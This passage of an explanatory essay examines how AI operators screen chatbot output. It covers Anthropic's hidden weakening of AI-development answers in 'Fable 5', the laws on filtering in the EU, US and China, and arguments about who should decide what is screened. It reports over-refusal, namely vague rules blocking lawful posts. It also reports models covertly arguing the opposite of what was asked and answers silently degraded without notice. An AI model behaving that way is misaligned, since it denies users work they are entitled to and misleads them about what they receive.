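Nobody outside Anthropic could tell which of these groups they were in. A university laboratory that trains small models might have been unaffected, or might have received weakened answers to its best questions. Although he sympathises with Anthropic's aims, thezvi thinks this uncertainty does more damage than a visible filter that affects more requests. Using hypothetical figures, he prefers openly switching 0.3% of requests to Opus over secretly limiting 0.03% and leaving users worried about 3%. In a million requests, the visible filter would interrupt 2,700 more than the hidden one but remove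 the doubt about 30,000.

He also points out that every AI company shapes its models in ways that users can't see, for instance by training them to avoid violent or sexual material. But the effects of such training generally stay in the model wherever it is used, so outsiders can find them by testing the model. Anthropic's limits applied only to certain requests and were designed so that users wouldn't notice them.

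### Did the policy protect the public or Anthropic?

Anthropic has given several reasons for limiting this kind of help, and they don't all concern the same people. In the system card, it worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports two more reasons that a spokesperson gave Fortune. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing models, and Claude could threaten national security by helping foreign adversaries get more out of their own chips. The later restriction on kernels for non-standard chips fits the national security concern.

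In its developer guide, Anthropic more bluntly describes the category as requests that could help develop "competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict. It also warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the restriction. This description covers even a competitor with excellent safeguards, so the safety argument can't justify the whole restriction.

Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while denying others the same help. He argued that if the goal were to slow down AI, the leading company should be the one to abstain. Anthropic confirms part of his premise in the card, which says it uses Mythos 5 extensively in its daily work. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect told WIRED that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do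 AI research.

Making the limits visible did not answer this objection, since competitors still get a weaker model for the same work. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

A hidden restriction can harm a competitor more than a visible one. A company that gets a refusal can try another model the same afternoon, while one that gets a plausible but weakened design might spend weeks building on it. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called the measure a form of market entrenchment and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to downgrade these requests, as it did for biology. Two days later, Anthropic was doing that. Lambert credited the company for the quick change but said it hadn't fully repaired the broken trust.

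### What one case can show about disclosure

Anthropic disclosed on the day of release that the policy existed, what subject it covered and how widely it expected the policy to apply. Most operators disclose less about their filters. But someone who had read the whole card still couldn't tell whether a particular answer was affected.

The card did allow outsiders to challenge the policy. Goldman and Willison both trace the protest to the passage in the card, and neither describes anyone detecting a weakened answer from Fable. A general disclosure can therefore be enough to get a policy changed, at least when it affects AI researchers who read system cards and have large audiences. A policy affecting pharmacists or novelists might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

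One case can't show how common hidden limits are. A company that applied them without publishing anything would probably have avoided the protest, and other operators could draw the wrong lesson from that. The case also provides no measurement of the harm, because outsiders had very little time to collect evidence. Anthropic replaced the hidden limits within days and then suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June under US export controls, as Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records.

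Users also cannot confirm that the hidden methods are gone. They can see a fallback, but an answer without a notice looks the same whether Anthropic left it alone or weakened it. To check, an independent auditor would need to run the same AI-development requests through the public service and an unrestricted copy of the model and compare the results.

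## What does the law allow, require and forbid?

Most of the laws that apply to screening were written to regulate something else, such as consumer contracts or websites that host other people's posts. Few courts have ruled on the output of AI services, and even fewer on output that a service withheld. Lawyers therefore often have to argue from the wording of a rule without earlier rulings to guide them.

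### May a contract reserve an open-ended right to alter answers?

Suppose a chatbot's terms include this clause: "We may block, change or replace any output at any time, for any reason and without notice." The clause is invented, but it combines rights that operators reserve separately in real contracts.

In the EU, a consumer could challenge a term in a chatbot contract under *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), usually called the Unfair Contract Terms Directive. The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so it could help someone who writes novels as a hobby but not someone who writes them for a living. It covers terms that the consumer had no chance to negotiate, as in almost every chatbot contract. Such a term is unfair if it goes against good faith and creates a "significant imbalance" between the two sides' rights and duties, to the consumer's detriment.

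The EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply both tests in Aziz (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage. To decide whether a clause creates an imbalance, a court compares the consumer's position under the clause with their position under national law without it. Without the sample clause, a subscriber could probably complain if the operator deliberately made answers worse, but the clause lets the operator do this and still collect the monthly fee.

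To assess good faith, a court asks whether a company dealing fairly could reasonably expect the consumer to accept the clause in individual negotiations. Under the directive's preamble, courts should also consider the parties' bargaining strength and whether the consumer had an inducement to agree. Most people would presumably accept a block on instructions for making nerve gas, but few would agree to pay €20 a month for answers that the company may secretly weaken. The sample clause allows both, so it would probably fail.

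The directive also lists terms that may be unfair. One lets the supplier change "any characteristics of the product or service" without a valid reason, which is very close to the sample clause. Another lets the supplier alone decide whether the service meets the contract. The list is only a guide, so a court can still find a listed term fair. A company can sometimes justify changing the terms of an open-ended contract by giving reasonable notice and letting the customer leave, but that exception doesn't expressly cover changes to the service itself.

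The operator's best defence is to argue that screened answers are the contract's main subject matter, which courts can't review under the directive. But this defence works only if the clause is in plain, intelligible language, and the Court of Justice held in Kásler (2014) that consumers must be able to work out the clause's economic consequences. A consumer couldn't work out from "for any reason" which answers they would lose.

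Pandit and colleagues argue that the contracts of six AI services are "potentially unfair" under the same directive. They also cite earlier research by Loos and Luzak, who thought terms from Google, Facebook and Twitter were unlikely to pass the directive's test. Both assessments come from researchers rather than courts.

An unfair clause doesn't bind the consumer, and the rest of the contract continues if it can. The Court of Justice decided in Banco Español de Crédito (2012) that national courts may not rewrite an unfair term into a milder one. An operator that claims too much could therefore end up with no contractual right to alter answers, though it would still have to obey laws on illegal content. A narrower clause would be safer:

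"We may withhold an answer, or use another model, when our checks indicate illegality or a risk of serious harm. We will tell you when this happens, and you can ask for a review."

Under the directive, consumers also get the more favourable reading of an ambiguous term, except in collective cases brought by bodies such as consumer groups. A court could therefore read Anthropic's right to "limit" outputs as permission to shorten an answer but not to weaken it secretly.

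Pandit and colleagues found that DeepSeek's terms apply only Chinese law, wherever the user lives. Under the directive, such a clause doesn't remove consumers' protection if the contract has a close connection with an EU country, but enforcing a judgment against a company in China could still be difficult.

In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine for using an unfair term must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. But countries may reserve fines for terms that their law always treats as unfair, or for companies that keep using a term after a final ruling against it. In a country that does so, an operator that drops the sample clause as soon as it loses might pay no fine.

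### What quality of service can a European consumer expect?

A consumer who can't get a contract clause struck out may still be able to complain about the service. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) sets standards for digital content and services and has applied since January 2022.

The law covers paid services, and free ones if the company uses the consumer's personal data for more than running the service and complying with the law. Free chatbots probably qualify. All six services in the Dublin study reserved the right to use conversations for other purposes, such as research or analytics, so even a user who opts out of training may be protected.

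A service must match its contract and have the qualities that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. Ordinary screening should meet this standard, because every major chatbot does it. A student would have a better case if a company advertised its chatbot as a biology tutor and then blocked most biology questions, because advertising affects what a consumer can reasonably expect.

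To lower the standard, an operator must inform the consumer specifically about the shortcoming, and the consumer must have "expressly and separately accepted" it when making the contract. Ticking a box to accept the full terms wouldn't be enough, but ticking a separate box that read "I understand that this model doesn't answer most biology questions" might be.

For a continuing service such as a subscription, the company has to prove that the service met the standard during the period in question. This helps users because they can't inspect the filter. But the rule applies to faults that become apparent, and users may never notice a fault in an answer that was secretly weakened.

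If the service falls short, the consumer can first ask the company to fix it. If that fails, the consumer can get a price reduction in proportion to the lost value. Suppose excessive blocking makes a €20-a-month subscription worth a quarter less for three months. The reduction would be €20 × 0.25 × 3, or €15, and the company would have 14 days to pay it. A paying consumer can also end the contract unless the company proves that the problem is minor.

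The directive has separate rules for changes beyond those needed to keep the service up to standard. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the change must cost the consumer nothing, and the company must explain it clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must normally give reasonable advance notice and let the consumer end the contract free of charge within 30 days.

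The sample clause fails these conditions because it allows changes for any reason and without notice. Many real terms also seem open to legal challenge, since all six services in the Dublin study reserved the right to make changes without notice. A consumer doesn't have to accept a term that takes these rights away.

The law is less clear on when a filter counts as a change to the service. Adding a filter that blocks a whole subject looks like a change, while a block by a filter already in place when the user subscribed looks more like the service working as designed. Retraining a classifier falls somewhere between the two, and no leading judgment settles the point.

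### American contract and deception law

The United States has no general federal law against unfair consumer terms, so an American court would start with the contract and the law of the relevant state. OpenAI's American terms specify California law.

California courts read a duty of good faith into every contract. A company with discretion under a contract must not use that discretion to deprive the customer of the benefit of the deal. But the courts generally won't use this duty to cancel a right that the contract expressly grants, as the California Supreme Court explained in Carma Developers v. Marathon (1992). A broad, explicit clause could therefore help an operator in California, though its breadth would count against the operator in Europe.

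An operator can still reserve too much power in its terms. In Harris v. Blockbuster (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause because Blockbuster had kept the right to change the contract at any time. The court considered Blockbuster's promise illusory, meaning it didn't commit the company to anything. A user could make the same argument about an operator that promises answers but reserves the right to replace any of them.

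Courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. In California, this requires both an unfair bargaining process and a harsh result. Take-it-or-leave-it terms help to show that the process was unfair, but a harsh result is harder to show when the user can cancel a cheap subscription at the end of the month. OpenAI's US terms send most disputes to private arbitration, so courts may get few chances to decide these questions.

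The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, can act without a contract claim. It treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. A company that advertises a powerful model and secretly weakens some of its answers could be deceptive under that test. Anthropic could respond that it disclosed its hidden limits on Fable 5 in the model's system card, but few customers would have found the passage in a 319-page document.

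A company that makes no claim about changing its AI's answers is harder to accuse of deception, because the FTC has traditionally treated complete silence differently from a half-truth. The FTC could instead call the practice unfair, but it would have to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits didn't outweigh. Consumers can hardly avoid a change they can't see, but one poor answer is rarely a substantial injury. There is no established precedent for applying either theory to altered AI answers.

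In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The order assumes that changing a truthful answer can be deceptive. An executive order can't override a state law, so courts would have to decide whether that assumption is right. If they agreed with it, operators could also face deception claims for changing truthful answers voluntarily and without notice, since that would seem at least as deceptive as making changes a state law requires.

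### Must an operator screen?

China has the broadest duty to screen. Britain, Australia and several American states require it for particular services, subjects or users.

| Rules | Chatbots covered | What the operator must address | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Illegal content, including political content that the state forbids | August 2023 |
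| UK Online Safety Act | Those that search the web, let users share content or can generate pornography | Illegal content and content harmful to children, depending on the service | Illegal content from March 2025; main child-safety duties from July 2025 |
| Australian industry codes | Several kinds of service, including companion chatbots | Children's access to sexual, violent and self-harm material | March 2026 |
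| New York's companion law | Companion chatbots | Users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Suicide and self-harm content, and sexually explicit images for known minors | January 2026 |

Under the Chinese measures, a provider is responsible for what its model generates. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating or sending it, correct the model and report to the authorities. These duties may help explain DeepSeek's "Content Exists Risk" error, although the message doesn't identify a particular rule.

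Under a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, a provider needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

This is a rare official limit on false positives, but it is weaker than it looks because providers write their own questions and political censorship determines many of the "correct" refusals. British and American legislators could adopt a similar limit without the political censorship. Under their current rules, companies face penalties when harmful material gets through but no comparable limit on blocking harmless answers, so a cautious company has a reason to block some harmless answers to avoid missing harmful ones.

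Ofcom, which enforces the British Act, said in November 2024 that the Act covers services where users share AI-generated material and chatbots that search several websites. A chatbot can fall outside the Act if it only talks privately to one person, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography. In January 2026, Ofcom began investigating X over sexualised images made with Grok. The Act clearly covers X because it is a social network. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbots.

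The Australian codes deal more directly with private conversations. They require companion chatbots to protect children from sexual, violent and self-harm content, and they require the riskiest services to check users' ages. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, had already demanded information from four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI, in October 2025.

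California's law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and excludes ordinary customer-service bots. An operator must have a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. It's unclear whether the law covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. Many people use ChatGPT as a companion, but OpenAI could argue that the law targets products built for that purpose.

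The EU takes a different approach in its Digital Services Act, which applies to services that transmit, store or search for other people's information. Article 8 of the adopted text, which the Council of the European Union published in 2022, bars governments from giving these services a general duty to monitor what they store. The largest services must still assess and reduce serious risks, which in practice may require screening.

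### Must it tell the user?

Two articles of the Digital Services Act come close to requiring companies to tell users about screening. Article 14 requires a company to explain in its terms any restrictions on information that users provide. The terms must describe its moderation tools, including automated decisions and human review. The company must also apply the restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for users' freedom of expression.

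Article 17 covers individual decisions, but only by hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A hosting service that restricts a user's content for breaking the law or its terms must give "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must include the action taken, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the rule involved and how to challenge the decision. A blocked chatbot user who received such a statement would have almost everything needed for an appeal.

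Both articles apply to information that the user provided. A chatbot's answer comes from the model, so neither article seems to require notice when an operator withholds or edits an answer. Merely storing the finished answer in the user's history doesn't obviously change that.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept that answers fall outside the definition of hosting, but argue that users' prompts fall inside it. They reason that each prompt carries an implied request for storage because users can return to old conversations and continue them. Other scholars they cite regard the model as the author of the text and doubt that a chatbot is a hosting service at all.

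If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, whether an operator must explain a block depends on whether the user's prompt or the generated answer caused it. When a classifier stops a prompt for breaking the operator's terms, the operator has arguably suspended part of the service because of information the user provided, and so owes the user reasons. If the same classifier stops the answer instead, the operator probably has no such duty, although the user sees much the same thing.

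| What the operator does | Does Article 17 require reasons? |
| --- | --- |
| Removes a user's public custom GPT for breaking its terms | Almost certainly |
| Closes an account because of the user's prompts | Probably, if storing prompts counts as hosting |
| Stops a prompt for breaking its terms | Arguable |
| Withholds an answer that the model wrote | Probably not |
| Edits or weakens an answer | Probably not |

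Anthropic's new usage policy, under which a block does not necessarily mean a violation, could weaken users' position further. Article 17 applies only when a company acts because content is illegal or breaks its terms. Anthropic could argue that neither reason applies to a block inside its safety margin, so it owes no explanation.

OpenAI's moderation page covers much of what Article 14 requires, including automated tools and human review, and adds that ChatGPT search may not link to sites with illegal, harmful or sensitive content. But the Act requires this information in the terms, and it's debatable whether a separate page qualifies. OpenAI also says that it "may" give users reasons after enforcement, but Article 17 requires reasons for actions such as removing a custom GPT.

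### Does ChatGPT's new EU status cover private chats?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, described ChatGPT as the first AI chatbot to be designated this way. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Until then, ChatGPT has only the Act's general duties for search engines.

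ChatGPT is well above the size threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists about 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier. The figure counts only people who use ChatGPT's search feature.

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say it is unclear whether the stricter duties cover the chat function. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, which suggests that the chat function may be excluded. But a designated company must also assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function could be one.

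A narrow reading would be hard to apply because ChatGPT often automatically determines whether to search, so two similar questions in one conversation could fall under different rules. Lorente and Gardhouse would go further and treat even answers without a web search as search results, because the model draws on knowledge taken from much of the internet. That seems too broad, since the Act defines a search engine as a service that searches websites, and a model answering without a web search doesn't do that.

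In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) finds the designation defensible because the Act allows search results in any format. But he warns that some of the Act's rules fit chatbots poorly, since the EU designed them for services that spread other people's content. He commented two days after the announcement and had only the Commission's brief press release to rely on, because the Commission hadn't yet published the decision.

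It is also unclear whether a search engine counts as a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it does, but acknowledge that scholars disagree. If it doesn't, Article 17 wouldn't apply to ChatGPT as a search engine, however large it is. Designation therefore doesn't give users a clear right to an explanation for each blocked answer.

It may still help them indirectly. OpenAI will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, and submit to independent audits. Regulators could ask whether its filters block too much lawful speech. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study serious risks. The researchers could ask for counts of blocked answers, although OpenAI might object that blocks in ordinary chats aren't part of the search service.

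### Why an AI label doesn't disclose a change

The EU's AI Act has its own transparency rules in Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. They cover four things relevant to generated content:

- A company must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.
- The provider of a generative system must mark its output so that software can detect it as AI-made. There is an exception for tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied.
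- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.
- Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

None of these rules requires an operator to disclose that it has blocked, edited or weakened an answer. Suppose a model lists five side effects of a medicine and a filter removes two. The operator must mark the answer as AI-generated whether it lists five side effects or three, so the reader cannot tell from the mark that anything is missing. The watermark Anthropic introduced to comply with the Act has the same limitation.

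European users might have a stronger case under general consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids companies to leave out important information that an average consumer needs for a buying decision. A policy of secretly weakening answers could count as such information, since some customers would cancel if they knew about it, but a single blocked answer probably wouldn't. This argument is plausible, but courts haven't settled it.

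Mast thinks the two EU laws could complement each other, with the AI Act covering risks in the model and the Digital Services Act covering how people use the service. A change made by a separate filter doesn't fit neatly under either law, because the filter isn't part of the model and the text it changes doesn't come from the user.

### Does screening change who is liable?

American websites rely heavily on Section 230, a federal law from 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers objectionable.

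The first protection is a poor fit for chatbots, because anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as one of its providers, and an operator's own system writes the chatbot's answers. Operators can argue that the model only rearranges material from its training data and the user's prompt. Most commentators find this unconvincing, and the law's two original sponsors have said they didn't intend the law to cover generative AI. No appeals court has settled whether the protection applies.

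Editing an answer is unlikely to help the operator. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses Section 230 protection when it materially contributes to making content unlawful. A filter that removes an insult doesn't do this. But if a filter removed the mention of a person's acquittal and left an accusation that they committed fraud, the operator would have created the false statement.

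The second protection may be more useful. In Barnes v. Yahoo (2009), the same court noted that a company can use this protection even if it helped create the content. An operator could therefore use it to defend blocking its own model's answer. The argument is weaker for secretly worsening an answer, because the law protects restricting access to objectionable material, and giving a user poor engineering advice doesn't clearly do that.

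Screening can also produce evidence against the operator. In Raine v. OpenAI, a California lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denies liability. If the figure is right, the parents can argue that the company had a working detector and failed to act on its warnings. An operator with no detector wouldn't have that record, but it would face the question of why it didn't have one.

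In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, so telling users about a system's limits can protect a company in court. The ruling doesn't show that a general warning would excuse deliberately changing the system's output.

European law protects operators less. The Digital Services Act limits the liability of companies that store users' information, and they don't lose that protection just because they voluntarily look for illegal content. But an answer a model generates isn't the user's information. In November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The first-instance ruling was open to appeal, but it conflicts with terms of service that make users solely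 responsible for outputs.

A new EU directive on product liability will also cover software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation if a defective product causes death, injury or certain other losses. A missing or broken safety filter could count as a defect. A wrongly blocked answer would seldom lead to a claim, because the directive doesn't cover inconvenience or lost income.

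### Is a filter protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, not private companies. A user therefore has no constitutional claim against OpenAI or Anthropic for blocking an answer. American courts have applied this principle to online services many times, including in Prager University v. Google (2020), which concerned restrictions on YouTube videos.

Operators may have a First Amendment claim against laws that tell them what to filter. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court compared social media companies to newspaper editors and said the First Amendment protects the expressive choices they make when they apply their own content rules to decide which posts to include in a feed. An AI operator can argue that its filtering is the same kind of editorial judgement, since its staff write rules on what the product should and shouldn't say, and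 classifiers apply them.

The comparison has weaknesses. Newspaper readers know that an editor chose what was published, while a chatbot's user sees a private answer and may not know that a filter exists. Justice Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether a company expresses anything when it lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful. A classifier's mistakes look even less like expression, because nobody at the company chose them. Anthropic also says that its copyright blocks don't reflect its judgement of the content, which would weaken a claim that every block is an editorial decision.

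If an operator successfully argues that the First Amendment protects its filtered answers as its own expression, it may also have to accept responsibility for them. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations are the company's own speech, Section 230 doesn't protect them. Other courts don't have to follow that decision, and some may see no conflict between the two protections.

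Garcia v. Character Technologies came closest to testing these questions for a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had long, intimate conversations with the service's characters before his death. Garcia claimed, among other things, that the service was faulty in design, and complained that it lacked age checks and a way for users to exclude indecent content. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

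In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, because the company hadn't explained why words assembled by a language model should count. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

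The judge left open whether AI output is speech, to be decided later in the case, although many accounts say she ruled that it isn't. She also didn't decide whether the app was defective, whether better filtering would have saved Setzer or whether filtering is an editorial act. She didn't rule on Section 230 because the defendants hadn't relied on it in that motion. Other courts may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

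The case never reached the later stage because Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with similar claims by other families. They didn't disclose the terms, and there was no verdict or appeal ruling.

A law requiring operators to announce every altered answer would also raise a constitutional question, because it would force companies to speak. American courts allow the government to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures if they aren't too burdensome. One appeals court upheld a Texas law that made social media companies explain individual removals, while another blocked a similar requirement in Florida. In Moody, the Supreme Court set both decisions aside without settling the question. A short automatic notice such as "A filter changed this answer" would be much less burdensome than a written explanation, so courts would be more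 likely to uphold a law requiring it.

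## Who should decide what is screened: the operator or the user?

Courts and legislators have left most screening decisions to operators. Whether operators should make those decisions depends on what they are trying to protect, which could be other people, the user or their own business. It also depends on how they screen, because openly refusing to answer is very different from secretly changing an answer.

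In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom to prevent harm to others, but not merely for the adult's own good. Philosophers call the second kind of restriction paternalism. One of Mill's examples was the sale of poison. His distinction is still useful here, although he was writing about laws and social pressure, and a company that declines to write something doesn't stop anyone from writing it themselves.

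### Harm to people outside the conversation

The best argument for letting the operator decide is that some outputs can harm people who never use the service. If a model helps someone make a nerve agent, the victims haven't agreed to the risk, and the user can't agree on their behalf. Only the operator can stop the answer before the user sees it.

This argument gets stronger as models improve. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, tracks how models score on tasks such as working out why a lab experiment failed. Scores have clearly risen from one generation to the next. Some newer models do score below older ones in the same family, because their developers added safeguards that block the riskier tasks.

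The engineer behind ./techtipsy objects that criminals use models without safeguards, and compares Claude to a knife, which anyone can buy without applying for permission. The comparison works fairly well for a one-line security fix, which a freely available model completed, but badly for biology if Anthropic is right that Fable 5 offers help people couldn't find elsewhere.

Outsiders have to take much of that claim on trust. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB means chemical and biological) notes that Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of the model to assess several other dangers, but disclosed no independent assessment of this one. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* accuses the company of making strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology, and warns that the resulting regulation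 could delay new treatments.

Neither criticism shows that the danger is small. But Anthropic measures the danger, sets the filter and judges whether the filter is too broad. If outsiders checked its measurement of the danger, the filter and Anthropic's judgment of its breadth would be easier to accept.

### What only the operator can see

An operator can also notice patterns across many requests. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* explains that someone can divide a dangerous project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. A question about growing bacteria could come from a student, one about drying powders from a food manufacturer, and one about ventilation from a heating engineer. If all three come from one account, along with 40 more like them, the operator has reason to investigate.

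This is a good argument for monitoring accounts over time, but a much weaker one for filtering each exchange separately, since that stops the food manufacturer and may still miss the project. An operator that finds a worrying pattern can suspend one account without blocking anyone else's questions.

Monitoring has its own drawback, since the operator has to store conversations to compare them. Some users would reasonably prefer an occasional wrong block to having their messages stored for a month.

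### May a company refuse what it finds wrong?

A print shop can refuse to print a legal but racist leaflet, and few people would say this violates the customer's freedom. Some rules in Anthropic's usage policy are similar. The company bans erotic chats, which are legal for adults in many countries, and "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. It also forbids customers to use Claude to pick out content for a government to censor.

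Conscience is a reason to decline a job, not to accept it and secretly do something else. A printer who took a customer's money and secretly toned down the leaflet would be cheating, however bad the leaflet was.

The printer's right to refuse also does the customer little harm because there are other printers. If a town had only one printer, that printer's opinions would determine what anyone there could have printed.

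### Lawful information and private answers

Most requests are for lawful information, so users can argue that they should decide what is screened. A library lends toxicology textbooks to adults without asking why they want them. Operators can reply that a librarian sees the borrower, but they can't see a chatbot's user, who may be 13 years old or in a suicidal crisis.

That reply is strong for those two groups, and Mill would have accepted it. He excluded children from his principle, and he thought an official could seize someone who was about to step onto a bridge they didn't know was unsafe. But if the danger was only possible, he thought a warning was enough and the person should decide. An adult who asks about a risky diet or a dangerous mountain route faces only a possible danger, so the operator can add a warning and still answer.

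Users can also argue that a private answer isn't a publication. Social networks remove insults and hateful posts partly because thousands of people might see them, whereas a chatbot's answer has one reader. For example, a historian who asks a chatbot for a typical piece of 1930s propaganda hasn't insulted anyone.

Letting users decide what is screened works better for offensive text than for dangerous instructions, because a single reader can use the instructions to harm others. It also fails when the user plans to publish the output. Someone who asks for 500 fake restaurant reviews receives them in private, but the reviews will mislead the restaurant's customers once they are posted.

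### Do a few companies decide what people can say?

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) raise this worry in *"That Violates My Policies"*, a report from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. The report covers AI laws in five countries and the European Union, describes the practices of eight developers, and sums up the group's two earlier studies. In February 2024, the group examined the usage policies of six leading systems and tested their responses to prompts. It found that broad, vague rules often led to undue restrictions. For example, chatbots wouldn't write Facebook posts arguing against transgender women's participation in women's sport. By April 2025, some models had become more open.

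Vague rules are still easy to find. Anthropic currently bans "conspiratorial narratives" that target a person or organisation. An employee who believes managers hid a safety defect is alleging a conspiracy, and may be right. The employee cannot tell from the policy whether Claude should help write a complaint about it.

The 2024 study used a small set of hand-picked prompts, so it couldn't show how often restrictions occurred. For the October 2025 report, Greene and Shapiro, two Princeton researchers, built an automated test:

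1. They gave models headlines from prominent news outlets and had the models turn them into opinion questions, such as ones beginning with "should". After removing near-duplicates, they kept between four and eight questions per headline.
2. They asked each model under test to answer every question both yes and no, and to write social media posts based on each answer.
3. They counted refusals, which they call hard moderation. They then used GPT-4o to check whether each response took the side they had asked for. A response that took the other side counted as a sign of soft moderation.

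No model refused a request, and the direct answers mostly took the requested side, but some posts argued the opposite. When the researchers asked for posts answering "no" on 19 issues, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT each produced posts arguing "yes" 22% of the time. When they asked for "yes", GPT produced posts arguing "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%.

These figures probably overstate deliberate control. An American and a Chinese company are unlikely to have reached the same 22% through policy alone. Both models also went wrong much more often when asked to argue "no", so they may be worse at arguing against a proposal. GPT-4o could also have misread some posts, such as those that stated the opposing view before attacking it.

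The differences between topics are better evidence, because a general weakness at arguing "no" wouldn't explain why DeepSeek resisted writing posts that accused China of destabilising the Middle East, while GPT resisted posts against free-speech principles. Greene and Shapiro attribute such differences to the companies' design choices, because they think the training data of large commercial models is unlikely to vary much. That seems plausible, but their test can't distinguish the effects of a filter from those of the model's own training.

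Operators can argue that users who object to their screening are free to switch services. Companies differ widely in what they refuse, so a novelist blocked by one chatbot can often use another. But an employee whose company allows only one assistant can't switch, and neither can a pupil with a school account.

### Why an altered answer is worse than a block

A user who is refused an answer can look elsewhere, but may act on an altered one. The reversed posts in the Princeton test are a mild case, because anyone who asked for an argument against a policy would notice an argument in its favour, whereas a missing warning is much harder to notice.

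Anthropic's worry that people would probe a visible safeguard on Fable 5 is a reason to keep the classifier's score secret, but for most subjects it doesn't justify hiding that a filter acted.

The three possible reasons for screening therefore justify different things:

| Reason | Refusing openly | Changing the answer | Hiding the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harm to others | Yes, if a block makes the harm less likely | Yes, with a notice | Only in an extreme case, with an outside check |
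| Harm to the user | For children and people in crisis; a warning is usually enough for others | Adding a warning or helpline is fine, but removing facts is risky | No, because the user may rely on what is left |
| The operator's business | Yes, if customers know before they pay | Only if the customer agrees | No |

Commercial reasons for screening aren't improper in themselves, since any seller can decide what to sell, but they can be mixed up with safety reasons. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biology work now goes beyond computer tests. Anthropic's filters also make Fable unusable for professional drug development. Nothing suggests that the drug programme influenced the filters, but a company with an interest in a field is poorly placed to decide alone who else may work in it.

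### Three requests

A patient who gets botulinum toxin injections for migraine asks how much would be too much and which symptoms to watch for. The question involves both toxicology and symptoms. Under the rules Anthropic announced in August, Fable 5 can help people understand symptoms, but toxicology requests still go to Opus 5.

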